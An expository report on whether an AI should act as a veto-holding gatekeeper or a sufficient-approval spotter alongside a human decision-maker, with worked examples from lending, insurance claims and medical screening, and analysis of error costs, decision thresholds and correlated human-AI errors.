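# Gatekeeper and spotter roles for AI in joint decisions with people, and their effect on an organisation's risk

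## Joint decisions and the two roles an AI can hold

Organisations increasingly have a person and an AI system judge the same case, and they then need a rule for turning the two verdicts into one decision. At a lender, for example, a loan officer and an AI might each assess every application and answer yes or no. The lender needs to decide in advance whose verdict prevails when they disagree. That choice affects which mistakes the lender makes, how many it makes, and how readily it lends to people it is unsure about.

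Here, a proposal is any case that awaits a yes-or-no decision, such as a loan application, a job applicant, an insurance claim or a scan. A proposal is good if the organisation should approve it and bad if it should not. The organisation can make two kinds of error. A wrong approval (a commission error or false positive) accepts a bad proposal, such as a loan to someone who will not repay. A wrong rejection (an omission error or false negative) turns down a good one, such as a loan to someone who would have repaid. A lender's accounts show defaults, but wrong rejections usually go unrecorded.

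Two simple rules can settle the disagreements. Under unanimity, the lender makes the loan only if the officer and the AI both approve it. Under polyarchy, one approval from either of them is enough. Suppose that each approves 80% of good applications and 20% of bad ones, and that their mistakes are independent, so an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other. Unanimity then approves 64% of the good applications (0.8 × 0.8) and 4% of the bad ones (0.2 × 0.2). Polyarchy rejects only the applications that both reject, so it approves 96% of the good ones and 36% of the bad. The officer's and the AI's individual accuracy is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the rule alone.

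### How organisations add up mistakes

This arithmetic dates from 1985, when the economists Sah and Stiglitz set out to compare whole economic systems in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*. They objected to economic models in which managers look up the right answer in a book of blueprints and never make mistakes. They assumed instead that people err, and argued that organisations differ in how they "aggregate" their members' errors. In their model, a project is good or bad, and each of two members judges it imperfectly and can pass on only a verdict, not the information behind it. A polyarchy, in which either member can approve a project, accepts more bad projects than a hierarchy, in which both must approve, but rejects fewer good ones.

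Both rules accept a project that two reviewers like and reject one that neither likes, so the better rule depends on whether projects with split verdicts make money on average. If they do, one approval should be enough, and a second review of an approved project is a waste. If they lose money, the second review is worthwhile, especially where bad projects are common and the loss on a bad one is large relative to the gain on a good one. In the lender's case above, split verdicts occur on 32% of good applications and 32% of bad ones. Disagreement between reviewers therefore doesn't indicate the borrower's quality, and the better rule depends only on the mix of applicants and the cost of each mistake.

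The fuller treatment, *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), added that an organisation's structure also influences the errors its members make, so a person's accuracy in one arrangement may not hold in another. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, put the two rules on a single scale. A committee of *n* members accepts a project if at least *k* of them approve. Unanimity is the case where *k* equals *n*, polyarchy has the same acceptance rule as a committee where *k* is one, and majority voting lies between.

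According to the same article, the older word "hierarchy" is a slightly misleading name for unanimity. A hierarchy accepts the same projects as a unanimous committee, but its upper level reviews only what the lower level has passed, so it spends less on reviewing. Sah and Stiglitz showed that an organisation with enough fallible reviewers in the right arrangement could select projects without any error, and that only the expense of reviewing prevents this. Software makes extra reviews cheap, but the result also requires reviewers whose errors are independent, and ten copies of one AI are unlikely to meet that requirement.

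Sah (1991) puts the contrast more plainly in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, saying that polyarchy gives a project a second chance while hierarchy sets it a second hurdle. Sah thought that second chances matter most for unfamiliar ideas, which even experts find hard to explain to one another. When photocopying became feasible, nearly all the big office-equipment companies saw no attractive market in it, and Xerox was the exception. Two economics journals rejected Black and Scholes's paper on option pricing before one of them accepted it. These cases illustrate the mechanism well, but they are successes picked out afterwards, and one could as easily list dreadful ideas that a single enthusiast pushed through.

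Sah and Stiglitz assumed that all members have the same aims and so disagree only in judgement. In their 1988 model, they also assumed that members are equally able. These assumptions fit poorly when one member is an AI, because a loan officer and a credit model may differ in accuracy, in the direction of their mistakes, and in the aims their decisions in effect serve.

### The gatekeeper and the spotter

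Organisation design, the study of how a group divides its work and combines the results, can extend these ideas by treating a person and an AI who make a decision together as a small organisation. One common arrangement is for each to specialise in what it does better. For example, the AI reads an applicant's credit record and a loan officer conducts the interview. When neither is clearly better at a task, it can help to have both make the same decision, because one may catch what the other misses. Their two assessments of a borrower can then be combined into a better one. Physical work rarely allows this, since two carpenters who each build the same table end up with two tables.

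Joint decisions between a person and an AI can be classified along two dimensions. The two may have different tasks or the same task, and they may work in sequence, so that only one output counts directly towards the decision, or in parallel, so that both do. Arrangements also differ in how the person and the AI can learn. Each may get separate feedback or feedback only on the joint result, and each may or may not see what the other saw. If an officer and an AI produce a credit assessment together, and the only feedback is that the loan defaulted, it is hard to work out whose part was wrong. The order of work also affects learning, because whoever comes second gains experience only of the cases the first sent on.

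The terms "gatekeeper" and "spotter" come from Csaszar and Eklund's *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026), a paper mostly about groups of people. In the paper, unanimity makes a group more cautious about risk than its members, and polyarchy makes it bolder. In a closing paragraph on further work, Csaszar and Eklund propose treating an AI as one more member, called a gatekeeper under unanimity and a spotter under polyarchy. They also warn firms not to see the AI as a neutral oracle, because what it favours depends on its training and constraints. A firm therefore has to choose the AI's role and dispositions together. They did not test the proposal with an experiment, and the names are useful mainly as labels for the two rules.

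A gatekeeper, then, is an AI whose approval is necessary. It holds a veto, and the lender makes no loan that it has turned down. A spotter is an AI whose approval is sufficient, so it can put through an application that the officer would have rejected. As long as the officer judges as before, a gatekeeper can only take loans away from the officer's list and a spotter can only add to it. (The word "gatekeeper" has other uses. A working paper described on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) applies "AI-gatekeepers" to outside bodies that help companies validate their compliance with AI regulation, which is a different matter.)

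An AI in either role can review applications before or after the officer. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications, half of them good, and the AI has the accuracy assumed earlier. It approves 400 good applications and 100 bad ones. If it is a gatekeeper and goes first, the officer reads those 500, and four in five of them are good. If it is a spotter and goes first, those 500 become loans at once and the officer reads the other 500, of which four in five are bad. The officer's workload is the same in both cases, but the pool is much worse when the AI is a spotter. Sah pointed out that human reviewers in a polyarchy should usually set a stricter standard because each one faces a pool that includes other people's rejects.

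### A role belongs to an act

Whether an AI is a gatekeeper or a spotter depends on what it is approving. In an early post about its claims system, the insurer Lemonade explained that its algorithms made one decision, whether to handle a claim automatically, and that its bot would either pay at once or pass the claim to a person. The bot is a spotter for payments because its approval is enough for a claim to be paid. But the company refuses a claim only if the bot has declined to pay it and a person then refuses it too, which makes the bot a gatekeeper for refusals.

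The roles reverse because, if either of two members can bring about a payment, a refusal needs both. The errors also swap. Paying a fraudulent claim is a wrong approval if the proposal is "pay this claim", but a wrong rejection if the proposal is "refuse this claim". A company that reports only that its AI "cannot refuse anyone" has described a spotter for payment, which may lead to more wrong payments.

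Roles can also differ between classes of case and change over time. By 2021 Lemonade was giving a more complicated account of its system. It said it would never let AI decide to reject a claim automatically, but would let its chatbot reject claims under preset rules (Mind Matters, 2021). Claims caught by such a rule get no second vote, whether or not the software is called AI.

Regulators can build the same asymmetry into a programme. WISeR is a pilot scheme for checking certain treatments under Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. CMS, the agency in charge, requires a licensed clinician to review every decision not to approve a request. Among private insurers, UnitedHealth, Cigna and Aetna have all similarly maintained that AI does not deny care, according to TechTarget's *Payers say AI doesn't deny care. The truth is more complex*. Stacie Sutter, of a company that manages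 billing for hospitals and doctors, told the publication that this is technically true but incomplete. The software approves the straightforward requests by itself and sends the rest to a clinician, so it determines which requests could be denied. Sutter works for the other side of these disputes and gave no figures on how often the routed requests are denied. Whatever that rate is, when an AI is a spotter for approval, the human reviewer sees only requests the AI did not approve, and presumably knows it.

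### Votes and advice

Both roles require the AI to have a vote, meaning that its verdict changes the outcome of at least some disagreements without anyone else's consent. Many systems treated as a second check lack this power. If the lender's AI marks an application "high risk" but the officer may lend anyway, the AI is only an adviser. Risk departments have long worked with this distinction. *The Rise of the Risk Steward* (deRitis, 2026) lists reviews, challenges and vetoes as their standard tools, and of these only a veto stops a deal by itself.

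What happens in each of the two possible disagreements shows which arrangement an organisation has. If the final decision always matches the two verdicts when they agree, and is never random, only four arrangements are possible.

| AI approves, officer rejects | AI rejects, officer approves | The AI's position |
|---|---|---|
| Loan made | Loan made | Spotter |
| No loan | No loan | Gatekeeper |
| No loan | Loan made | Adviser; the officer decides alone |
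| Loan made | No loan | Sole decision-maker; the officer only advises |

An AI's role in practice can differ from its formal role. An officer who follows every flag has handed the decision to the AI, even though the rulebook describes the flag as advice, and one who habitually dismisses flags leaves the AI with no influence. In both cases the calculations for unanimity and polyarchy give the wrong answer, because they assume a rule that combines two separate verdicts, while advice works by changing the one verdict that counts. Delay can also turn a flag into something close to a veto, because a flagged application that waits for a senior reviewer who never gets to it has in effect been refused.

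### What counts as the organisation's risk

In this report, an organisation's risk profile has three parts. The most familiar is its mix of wrong approvals and wrong rejections. When the lender in the opening example replaces unanimity with polyarchy, its chance of approving a bad application rises from 4% to 36%, and its chance of rejecting a good one falls from 36% to 4%.

An organisation's willingness to accept uncertain proposals is separate from how often it makes errors. Errors can be counted only if each proposal is either good or bad, but many proposals are gambles when the decision is made. A loan to a new restaurant might have a fair chance of a modest profit and a small chance of a total loss, and two lenders with the same information may reasonably disagree about whether to make it. The rule for combining verdicts can make an organisation more or less likely to take such bets,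 whatever each member would have chosen alone.

The remaining part is the spread of total losses, which averages don't show. Suppose two lenders each wrongly approve an average of twenty loans a year. At the first, the mistakes are independent of each other, so the yearly count is usually close to twenty. At the second, the AI misjudges one kind of borrower, who applies in large numbers one year in ten. That lender makes two hundred bad loans that year and none in the other nine. Only the second lender is likely to fail, because its bad loans all come in the same year.

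Sah made a related point about authority in general. If a sum is divided among many investment managers who act independently, the expected return is the same as with a single manager, but the results are less volatile. An AI that judges every application resembles the single manager. Hatmi (2026), in *The Flattening*, argues that generative AI can raise the average quality of an organisation's decisions while also raising its exposure to rare, extreme losses, because employees defer to the same outputs and so make the same mistakes. Ordinary productivity figures would not show this increased exposure, since they record the average.

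## How each role changes the rates of wrong approvals and wrong rejections

The loan officer approves a good application with probability h_G and a bad one with probability h_B. The AI's corresponding approval rates are a_G and a_B. For both, the wrong-approval rate is the approval rate for bad applications, and the wrong-rejection rate is one minus the approval rate for good ones. Suppose the officer approves 80% of good applications and 20% of bad ones, as before, but the AI is now the better judge and approves 90% of good applications and 10% of bad ones.

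With the AI as gatekeeper, an application passes only if both approve it. If their votes are independent, the chance of this is the officer's approval rate times the AI's:

- good applications: h_G × a_G = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72
- bad applications: h_B × a_B = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02

With the AI as spotter, an application fails only if both reject it, so the pair's approval rate is one minus the chance of two rejections:

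- good applications: 1 − (1 − h_G)(1 − a_G) = 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98
- bad applications: 1 − (1 − h_B)(1 − a_B) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

The votes must be independent among good applications and, separately, among bad ones. Mistakes that the two share would change all four results.

Following the AI's vote through the officer's decisions gives the same figures. A gatekeeper affects only the applications that the officer approves. It stops 90% of the bad ones, which cuts wrong approvals from 20% to 2%, but it also stops 10% of the good ones, which raises wrong rejections from 20% to 28%. A spotter affects only the applications that the officer rejects. It approves 90% of the good ones, so wrong rejections fall to 2%, but it also approves 10% of the bad ones, so wrong approvals rise to 28%. Neither role can reduce both kinds of error below the officer's own rates. With a more accurate AI, reducing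 one kind of error adds less of the other, but a gatekeeper adds no wrong rejections only if it never turns down a good application.

### Putting a price on the two errors

Which exchange is worth making depends on how common bad applications are and how much each mistake costs. Suppose the lender receives 1,000 applications, of which 200 are bad. It loses $8,000 on each bad loan and misses $500 of profit on each good borrower it turns away. The officer alone would make 40 wrong approvals, costing $320,000, and 160 wrong rejections, costing $80,000.

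It is convenient to measure such totals against the cost of rejecting every good application, here 800 × $500, or $400,000. Dividing by that amount gives a simple formula:

expected loss = wrong-rejection rate + K × wrong-approval rate

The cost ratio K is (share of bad proposals × cost of a wrong approval) ÷ (share of good proposals × cost of a wrong rejection). For this lender it is (0.2 × 8,000) ÷ (0.8 × 500), or 4. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) uses the same formula for panels of language models. Sah and Stiglitz had the same ratio in their 1988 model, and noted that an organisation that approved every proposal without looking at it would break even when K is 1, lose money when K is above 1, and make money when K is below 1.

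| Arrangement | Loss at K = 4 | Loss at K = 1 | Loss at K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| AI alone | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.125 |
| AI as gatekeeper | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| AI as spotter | 1.14 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Reject everything | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Approve everything | 4.00 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

At K = 4, the officer's mistakes cost $400,000 without AI, the same as lending to nobody. The officer judges four applications in five correctly, but the few bad loans they approve are so expensive that they cancel out the benefit of lending. A gatekeeper reduces the cost to $144,000, while a spotter raises it to $456,000. At K = 0.25 the order reverses, and the spotter has the lowest loss while the gatekeeper does worse than approving every application unread.

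The lender's own records would make the gatekeeper look more successful than it is, because they would show the fall in bad loans, from 40 to 4, but not the rise in good borrowers turned away, from 160 to 224. The gatekeeper is still the right choice at K = 4, but a lender that looked only at defaults would also choose it at K = 0.25, where it is the wrong choice.

### The best rule for each value of K

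The table compares arrangements already proposed, but one can also work out the best rule directly by deciding what to do with each possible pair of votes. Approving every application that receives a particular pair prevents some wrong rejections, which lowers the loss by the probability of that pair among good applications. It also adds some wrong approvals, which raises the loss by K times the pair's probability among bad applications. Approval is therefore worthwhile when the first probability divided by the second is greater than K. This ratio, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly the votes indicate a good application.

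| Votes | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 0.72 | 0.02 | 36 |
| AI approves, officer rejects | 0.18 | 0.08 | 2.25 |
| Officer approves, AI rejects | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Both reject | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.028 |

If K is between 2.25 and 36, only approval from both the officer and the AI is good enough evidence, so the AI should be a gatekeeper. If K is between 0.44 and 2.25, the AI's approval is enough by itself but the officer's is not, so the lender should follow the AI and ignore the officer. If K is between 0.028 and 0.44, approval from either one is enough, so the AI should be a spotter. If K is above 36 the lender should reject every application, and if K is below 0.028 it should approve every application, so in both cases the votes are not worth collecting.

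Engineers derived the same rule for radar and sonar networks. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) reviews work on networks in which each sensor sends a short message, often just yes or no, to a centre that must decide whether a target is present. When the sensors' observations are independent, the centre does best by comparing the likelihood ratio of the messages with a threshold.

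An organisation rarely knows K exactly, but the bands are wide enough to make a rough estimate useful. Li and Hai suggest estimating the share of bad proposals from past cases whose quality is known, expressing both costs in a common unit, and turning any uncertainty into a range for K. A lender that knows only that K lies between 3 and 30 can install a gatekeeper without further research. A range from 1 to 5 doesn't settle the choice, because the gatekeeper's loss is 0.30 against 0.20 for the AI alone at K = 1, but 0.38 against 0.60 at K = 5.

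### Why a better AI leaves less room for a joint decision

The officer never decides alone in this example, whatever the value of K. Following the officer would mean approving cases that only the officer approves and rejecting cases that only the AI approves, even though the AI's lone approval is stronger evidence. In the middle band, the more informative member therefore decides alone, and the width of the band depends on how much more informative that member is.

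The width of the middle band depends on each member's odds ratio, which is the odds of approving a good application divided by the odds of approving a bad one. The officer's odds are 4 to 1 for a good application and 1 to 4 for a bad one, so the officer's odds ratio is 16. The AI's odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9, so its odds ratio is 81. Dividing the band's upper edge by its lower edge (2.25 ÷ 0.44) gives about 5.1, the same as dividing the AI's odds ratio by the officer's (81 ÷ 16). These two results are always equal.

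If the AI were only as accurate as the officer, both kinds of split verdict would have a likelihood ratio of 1 and the middle band would disappear. The lender would want a gatekeeper for any K from 1 to 16 and a spotter for any K from about 0.06 to 1.

Suppose instead that the AI approves 98% of good applications and 2% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio when only the AI approves is (0.2 × 0.98) ÷ (0.8 × 0.02), or 12.25, so the gatekeeper is best only when K is above 12.25. The AI alone is best when K is between 0.08 and 12.25. At K = 4, the AI alone has a loss of 0.10. Requiring the officer's approval as well raises this to 0.23, because the officer rejects a fifth of the good applications and has few bad ones left to catch. On accuracy alone, then, a joint decision becomes harder to justify as AI improves, and it remains justified longest where one of the two errors is far more serious than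 the other.

Many organisations cannot let the AI decide alone, or don't want to. With the original accuracies, a gatekeeper is the better choice for them if K is above 1, and a spotter is better if K is below 1. Around K = 1, either role is still much better than the officer alone. A gatekeeper is better than the officer alone whenever K is above 0.44, and a spotter is better whenever K is below 2.25.

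Medical tests produce the same three bands. Böttcher and Felder's *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* compares ways to combine tests for prostate cancer. One blood marker detects 91% of cancers but correctly clears only 40% of men without the disease, while another detects 51% and clears 78%. The proposal is to go on to a biopsy and treatment, which is a bad proposal if the man doesn't have cancer, so a low probability of cancer means a high K. The paper sets the harm of treating a healthy man at about a third of the benefit of treating a sick one. Requiring both markers to be positive is then best for men with a 12% to 27% chance of cancer. The first marker alone, which has the higher odds ratio, is best from 27% to 44%, and acting on a positive result from either is best from 44% to 63%. The switches come at K values of roughly 0.95 and 0.45. These results also assume independent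 tests.

The calculation includes a cost for each test, which narrows the range in which a second test is worthwhile. The cost of an officer's time has the same effect. If the AI goes first as gatekeeper, the officer has to read 740 of the lender's 1,000 applications, compared with 260 if the AI is a spotter. At K = 4, the gatekeeper arrangement reduces the cost of mistakes by $56,000 compared with the AI alone, so adding the officer saves money only if each reading costs less than about $76.

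### Rare bad cases and cheap mistakes

K is the odds that a proposal is bad multiplied by the cost of a wrong approval relative to that of a wrong rejection. For the lender, odds of 1 to 4 and a cost 16 times as high give a K of 4. K would fall to 0.25 if a bad loan cost only $500, the same as a lost customer. It would also fall to 0.25 if a bad loan still cost $8,000 but only one applicant in 65 were bad, instead of one in five. The lender should use a spotter in either case.

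So the AI's role should depend on how many chances there are to make each mistake, as well as on how serious each mistake is. The National Academies give an example of screening for a slow-growing cancer, in which early detection adds half a year of survival and a false alarm takes away a twentieth of a year. Missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which by itself would suggest using a spotter. But if one person in a hundred has the cancer, there are 99 chances to raise a false alarm for every chance to miss a case, and K for the proposal "treat this person" is 99 × 0.1, or 9.9. With two readers as accurate as the officer and the AI, it would then be best to require both to agree before treating anyone.

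Redefining the proposal swaps the gatekeeper and spotter roles, as it did for Lemonade's claims, and changes K to 1/K. If a lender's K is 4 for making loans, it is 0.25 for refusing them. The lender's best arrangement is the same under both definitions, and can be described as a gatekeeper for loans or a spotter for refusals.

### Larger groups

A committee can require any number of approvals. If *n* equally accurate members each approve a proposal with probability *p*, the chance that at least *k* of them approve is the sum, for every *j* from *k* to *n*, of

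C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick *j* members out of *n*. For three reviewers who are each as accurate as the officer, the results are as follows.

| Approvals required | Good proposals approved | Bad proposals approved | Best when K is between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 51.2% | 0.8% | 4 and 64 |
| 2 of 3 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0.25 and 4 |
| 1 of 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 0.016 and 0.25 |

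Under the likelihood-ratio rule, requiring unanimity is best only if a proposal with even one vote against it is too risky to accept. Sah and Stiglitz derived this condition for a committee of any size. If every member is as accurate as the officer, K must be at least 1 for a committee of two, 4 for three, 16 for four and 64 for five. A lender that keeps adding reviewers and gives each one a veto will soon reject too many good borrowers, unless its K is very large.

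Sah and Stiglitz also showed that a committee should require more approvals when the pool of proposals is worse, and that the best number to require grows more slowly than the committee's size. If members make both errors equally often, improving their accuracy moves the best rule towards a simple majority, whether it was stricter or looser before.

Counting approvals is not always the best method when members differ in accuracy. With two officers at 80% and 20% and the AI at 90% and 10%, the best rule at K = 1 is a majority vote, with a loss of 0.14. The AI's verdict outweighs one officer's but not that of two who agree, so adding a second officer makes it worth consulting people again. At K = 4 the best rule is to approve only if the AI and at least one officer approve. Its loss is 0.28, compared with 0.36 for a majority and 0.44 for unanimity. Under this rule the AI has a veto and neither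 officer does, so no rule based only on the number of approvals can reproduce it.

Li and Hai tested the choice of *k* on 174,384 votes by 28 language models, which checked facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and the truth of answers. They estimated each model's approval rates on half the items, picked the *k* with the lowest predicted loss at values of K from 0.25 to 4, and measured the losses on the other half. This procedure, which treated the votes as independent, cut the average loss by about 13% compared with always using a majority, from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. The committees contained no people, so the test supports the method of choosing a threshold but does not show how well it works for a person paired with an AI.

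### The AI's cut-off depends on its role

An AI that assesses loans usually produces a score, and somebody chooses the cut-off above which the score counts as an approval. Raising the cut-off lowers both a_G and a_B. Plotting one against the other for every possible cut-off gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, and a single pair of approval rates is one point on it.

For an AI that decides alone, the best cut-off is the score at which the likelihood ratio equals K. At that score, the lender's expected gain from approving an applicant equals its expected loss. In a joint decision, the cut-off should suit the cases in which the AI's vote can change the outcome. A gatekeeper's vote can do so only when the officer approves. Bad applications are less common among those cases than among all applications, so the required ratio falls to K × h_B ÷ h_G. A spotter's vote matters only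 when the officer rejects, and bad applications are more common there, so the required ratio rises to K × (1 − h_B) ÷ (1 − h_G).

The size of the effect depends on how the scores are distributed. Suppose the scores of good and bad applicants follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that one cut-off produces the AI's 90% and 10%. At K = 4, the best cut-off for each role gives the following results.

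| The AI's role | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off | a_G | a_B | Loss at K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.36 |
| Sole decision-maker | 4 | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Spotter | 16 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.91 |

The original cut-off happens to be ideal for a gatekeeper at this K, so the comparison favoured that role. With a cut-off suited to deciding alone, the loss from letting the AI decide alone drops from 0.50 to 0.37, and the gatekeeper's advantage nearly disappears. The spotter is still a poor choice, but a strict cut-off lowers its loss from 1.14 to 0.91, making it better than the officer alone rather than worse. The bands given earlier (2.25 to 36 and so on) apply to an AI with a fixed cut-off, and comparing roles at the same cut-off can easily lead an organisation to choose the wrong one.

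Judging the AI by its accuracy when working alone can mislead in the same way. The strict spotter in the table misses 42% of good applications, which looks poor in isolation, yet it is the best spotter available at that K. Tsitsiklis warns in *Decentralized Detection* that the messages from sensors that best serve a network may be very poor as individual decisions. The best standard for each member depends on the others' standards and on the rule that combines them, so in principle the officer's standard should change along with the AI's.

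The remedy Viswanathan and Varshney describe is to find the best cut-offs for each possible combination rule and then compare the rules. This is easy for two members. If an extra approval can never turn a yes into a no, there are only six rules: gatekeeper, spotter, the first member alone, the second member alone, approve everything and reject everything. There are 168 rules for four members and 7,581 for five, so large groups need a simpler method.

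Research on diagnostic tests treats the same problem under the names "believe the negative" (both tests must be positive) and "believe the positive" (one is enough). A standard method chooses the two cut-offs together, to detect as many sick patients as possible at each rate of false alarms. But a hospital can't adjust a radiologist's standard, and it often can't alter an AI product it has bought. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, therefore fix the AI's cut-off and study how the pair performs.

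One of their datasets has 390 mammogram images from Emory University in Atlanta, 119 of them showing cancer. The proposal is to recall the woman for further tests, and the AI is a gatekeeper because a score below its cut-off rules out recall. The radiologists alone recalled 76.3% of the cancers and 23.2% of the healthy cases. With a strict AI cut-off, the pair would have recalled 62.2% of the cancers and 6.6% of the healthy cases, and with a more lenient one, 69.7% and 11.8%. With these rates in the loss formula, the loss is lowest for the strict gatekeeper when K is above about 1.4, for the lenient one when K is between about 0.6 and 1.4, and for the radiologists alone when K is below that. Mastrianni and colleagues calculated the pair's rates from past readings. They assumed that radiologists would keep the same standard once an AI had removed the low-scoring cases, but they think this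 is unlikely.

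## What happens when the human and the AI make the same mistakes

So far, the officer and the AI have made their mistakes independently of each other. Real pairs often don't. Both may rely on the same credit record, for example, and a well-forged payslip can deceive them both. Allowing for this requires a new formula for the chance that both approve an application:

P(both approve) = h × a + r × √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a))

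The formula applies separately to good and bad applications, with h and a as the officer's and the AI's approval rates for that kind. The correlation r is 0 if their votes are independent, and it rises as the votes match more often than they would by chance. At the original rates, the officer approves 80% of good applications and 20% of bad ones, and the AI approves 90% and 10%, so the square root is 0.12 for both kinds. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds 3.6 percentage points to the chance that both approve.

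With a gatekeeper, shared mistakes raise wrong approvals from 2% to 5.6%. Wrong rejections fall from 28% to 24.4%, because the human and the AI agree on more of the good applications. At K = 4 the extra wrong approvals outweigh this gain, so the loss rises from 0.36 to 0.47, close to the 0.50 of the AI alone. With a spotter, the share of good applications rejected rises from 2% to 5.6%, and the share of bad ones approved falls from 28% to 24.4%.

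### Where the shared errors fall

The correlation between the officer's errors and the AI's can differ between good and bad applications. A gatekeeper gives the lender a second chance to stop a bad loan, which is lost when the officer and the AI both wrongly approve it. A spotter gives good applicants a second chance, but it doesn't help those whom both wrongly reject. The table shows each role at a value of K that suits it.

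| Correlation of 0.3 on | Gatekeeper's loss at K = 4 | Spotter's loss at K = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither kind | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Good applications only | 0.32 | 0.126 |
| Bad applications only | 0.504 | 0.08 |
| Both kinds | 0.47 | 0.117 |
| (AI alone) | 0.50 | 0.125 |

If the shared errors are all on bad applications, the gatekeeper arrangement is slightly worse than letting the AI decide alone. The same is true of the spotter arrangement if the shared errors are all on good applications. A single correlation averaged over all cases can't reveal either problem.

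When the correlation r is the same for good and bad applications, the officer stops being useful at K = 4 once r passes about 0.39. At 0.67, the highest value these approval rates allow, the officer approves every bad application that the AI approves, so the officer's vote blocks only good ones, and the loss is 0.60. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) derives a general correlation threshold above which combining two judgements gains nothing. The same mathematics applies to two people, so a second opinion may add nothing if both doctors have the same habits, hospital and patients.

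Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence. When r is 0.3, the likelihood ratio of two approvals falls from 36 to 13.5. The gatekeeper is then best for K between 3.3 and 13.5, instead of between 2.25 and 36. The spotter is best for K between 0.07 and 0.31, instead of between 0.028 and 0.44. The middle band, where the AI should decide alone, widens to between 0.31 and 3.3. A lender with a K of 20 should use a gatekeeper if the errors are independent, but should make no loans if r is 0.3.

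### How often AIs fail together

The most detailed measurements so far compare AIs with one another. Li and Hai, whose votes from 28 language models tested the choice of threshold above, also used them to estimate how far the models' errors coincide. In their theory, each member has a hidden score for a case:

score = √ρ × shared part + √(1 − ρ) × private part

Both parts vary randomly from case to case, but the shared part is the same for every member. A member approves a case if its score falls below a cut-off, and that cut-off sets the member's approval rate. The number ρ is the correlation between two members' scores, and it can differ between good and bad cases. ρ is larger than r, the correlation between their yes-or-no votes. At the running example's rates for bad applications, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.33.

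Adding members averages out the private part of each member's error but leaves the shared part. If every member is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, a majority vote of infinitely many members is still wrong about 14% of the time, compared with 20% for one member. As ρ approaches 1, the results of every voting rule approach those of a single member.

The test material was 400 factual claims with evidence, 400 solutions to mathematics problems, 357 computer programs and 400 answers to questions that invite a common misconception. Some of the solutions and programs contained planted errors. Each model judged every item four times, once at a setting that minimises randomness and three times with some randomness. For openly available models from different families, ρ averaged 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. For repeated runs of one model the median was 1.00, so asking the same model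 three times and taking the majority gave almost no benefit. Choosing models from different families did not guarantee independence either. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear link between belonging to the same family and sharing errors on bad items.

Choosing the threshold for each K while assuming independence cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50, and including the measured correlations reduced it further to 50.77. The correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41% of cases but accounted for less than a fifth of the total improvement. An organisation that has not estimated K should therefore estimate it before measuring the correlations.

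One of their theoretical results is that overwhelming approval in a large committee can be a warning. If members share errors mostly on bad proposals, near-unanimity may be more typical of a bad proposal that nearly everyone misjudges than of a good one.

Other studies find large overlaps between models' errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Hill (2026),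 in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, cites a study by Kohli in which nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

### How often people and AIs fail together

None of those figures measures how often a loan officer and an AI would be wrong together. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) made the largest direct comparison of human and AI errors in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including factual questions, reasoning problems and records of AI behaviour that might be unsafe or deceptive. People made some of the judgements with an AI's help and others without it, and the most common answer among three people counted as the human verdict. The correlation between human and AI errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two AI models, Sonnet and Gemini.

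When people worked without help, they were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of the items, while Sonnet was right and they were wrong on 15.5%. Both were therefore wrong on about 22%, although independent errors at the same accuracy would have coincided on only 13%. If the correlation of 0.41 applied to the lender, the officer would add nothing to the AI at K = 4. But 0.41 isn't a good estimate for lending, because Shi and colleagues chose tasks that were difficult for AI and pooled very different kinds of question. Pooling can produce a correlation because people and AI both do worse on the harder sets.

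Other results range from almost no overlap to a great deal:

- On 89 management pitches, *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained models with the majority verdict of 48 experts. Both were right on 24, only the models on 32, only the experts on 13, and neither on 20. The correlation works out at about 0.03, so the errors were almost independent.
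- *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found a strong positive correlation between human and AI errors on one set of forecasting questions and a more modest one on another. Instructing the model to reason differently from people did not reliably remove it.
- In everyday reasoning problems, *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models often stumble on the same items, and that small changes of wording can trip up both.

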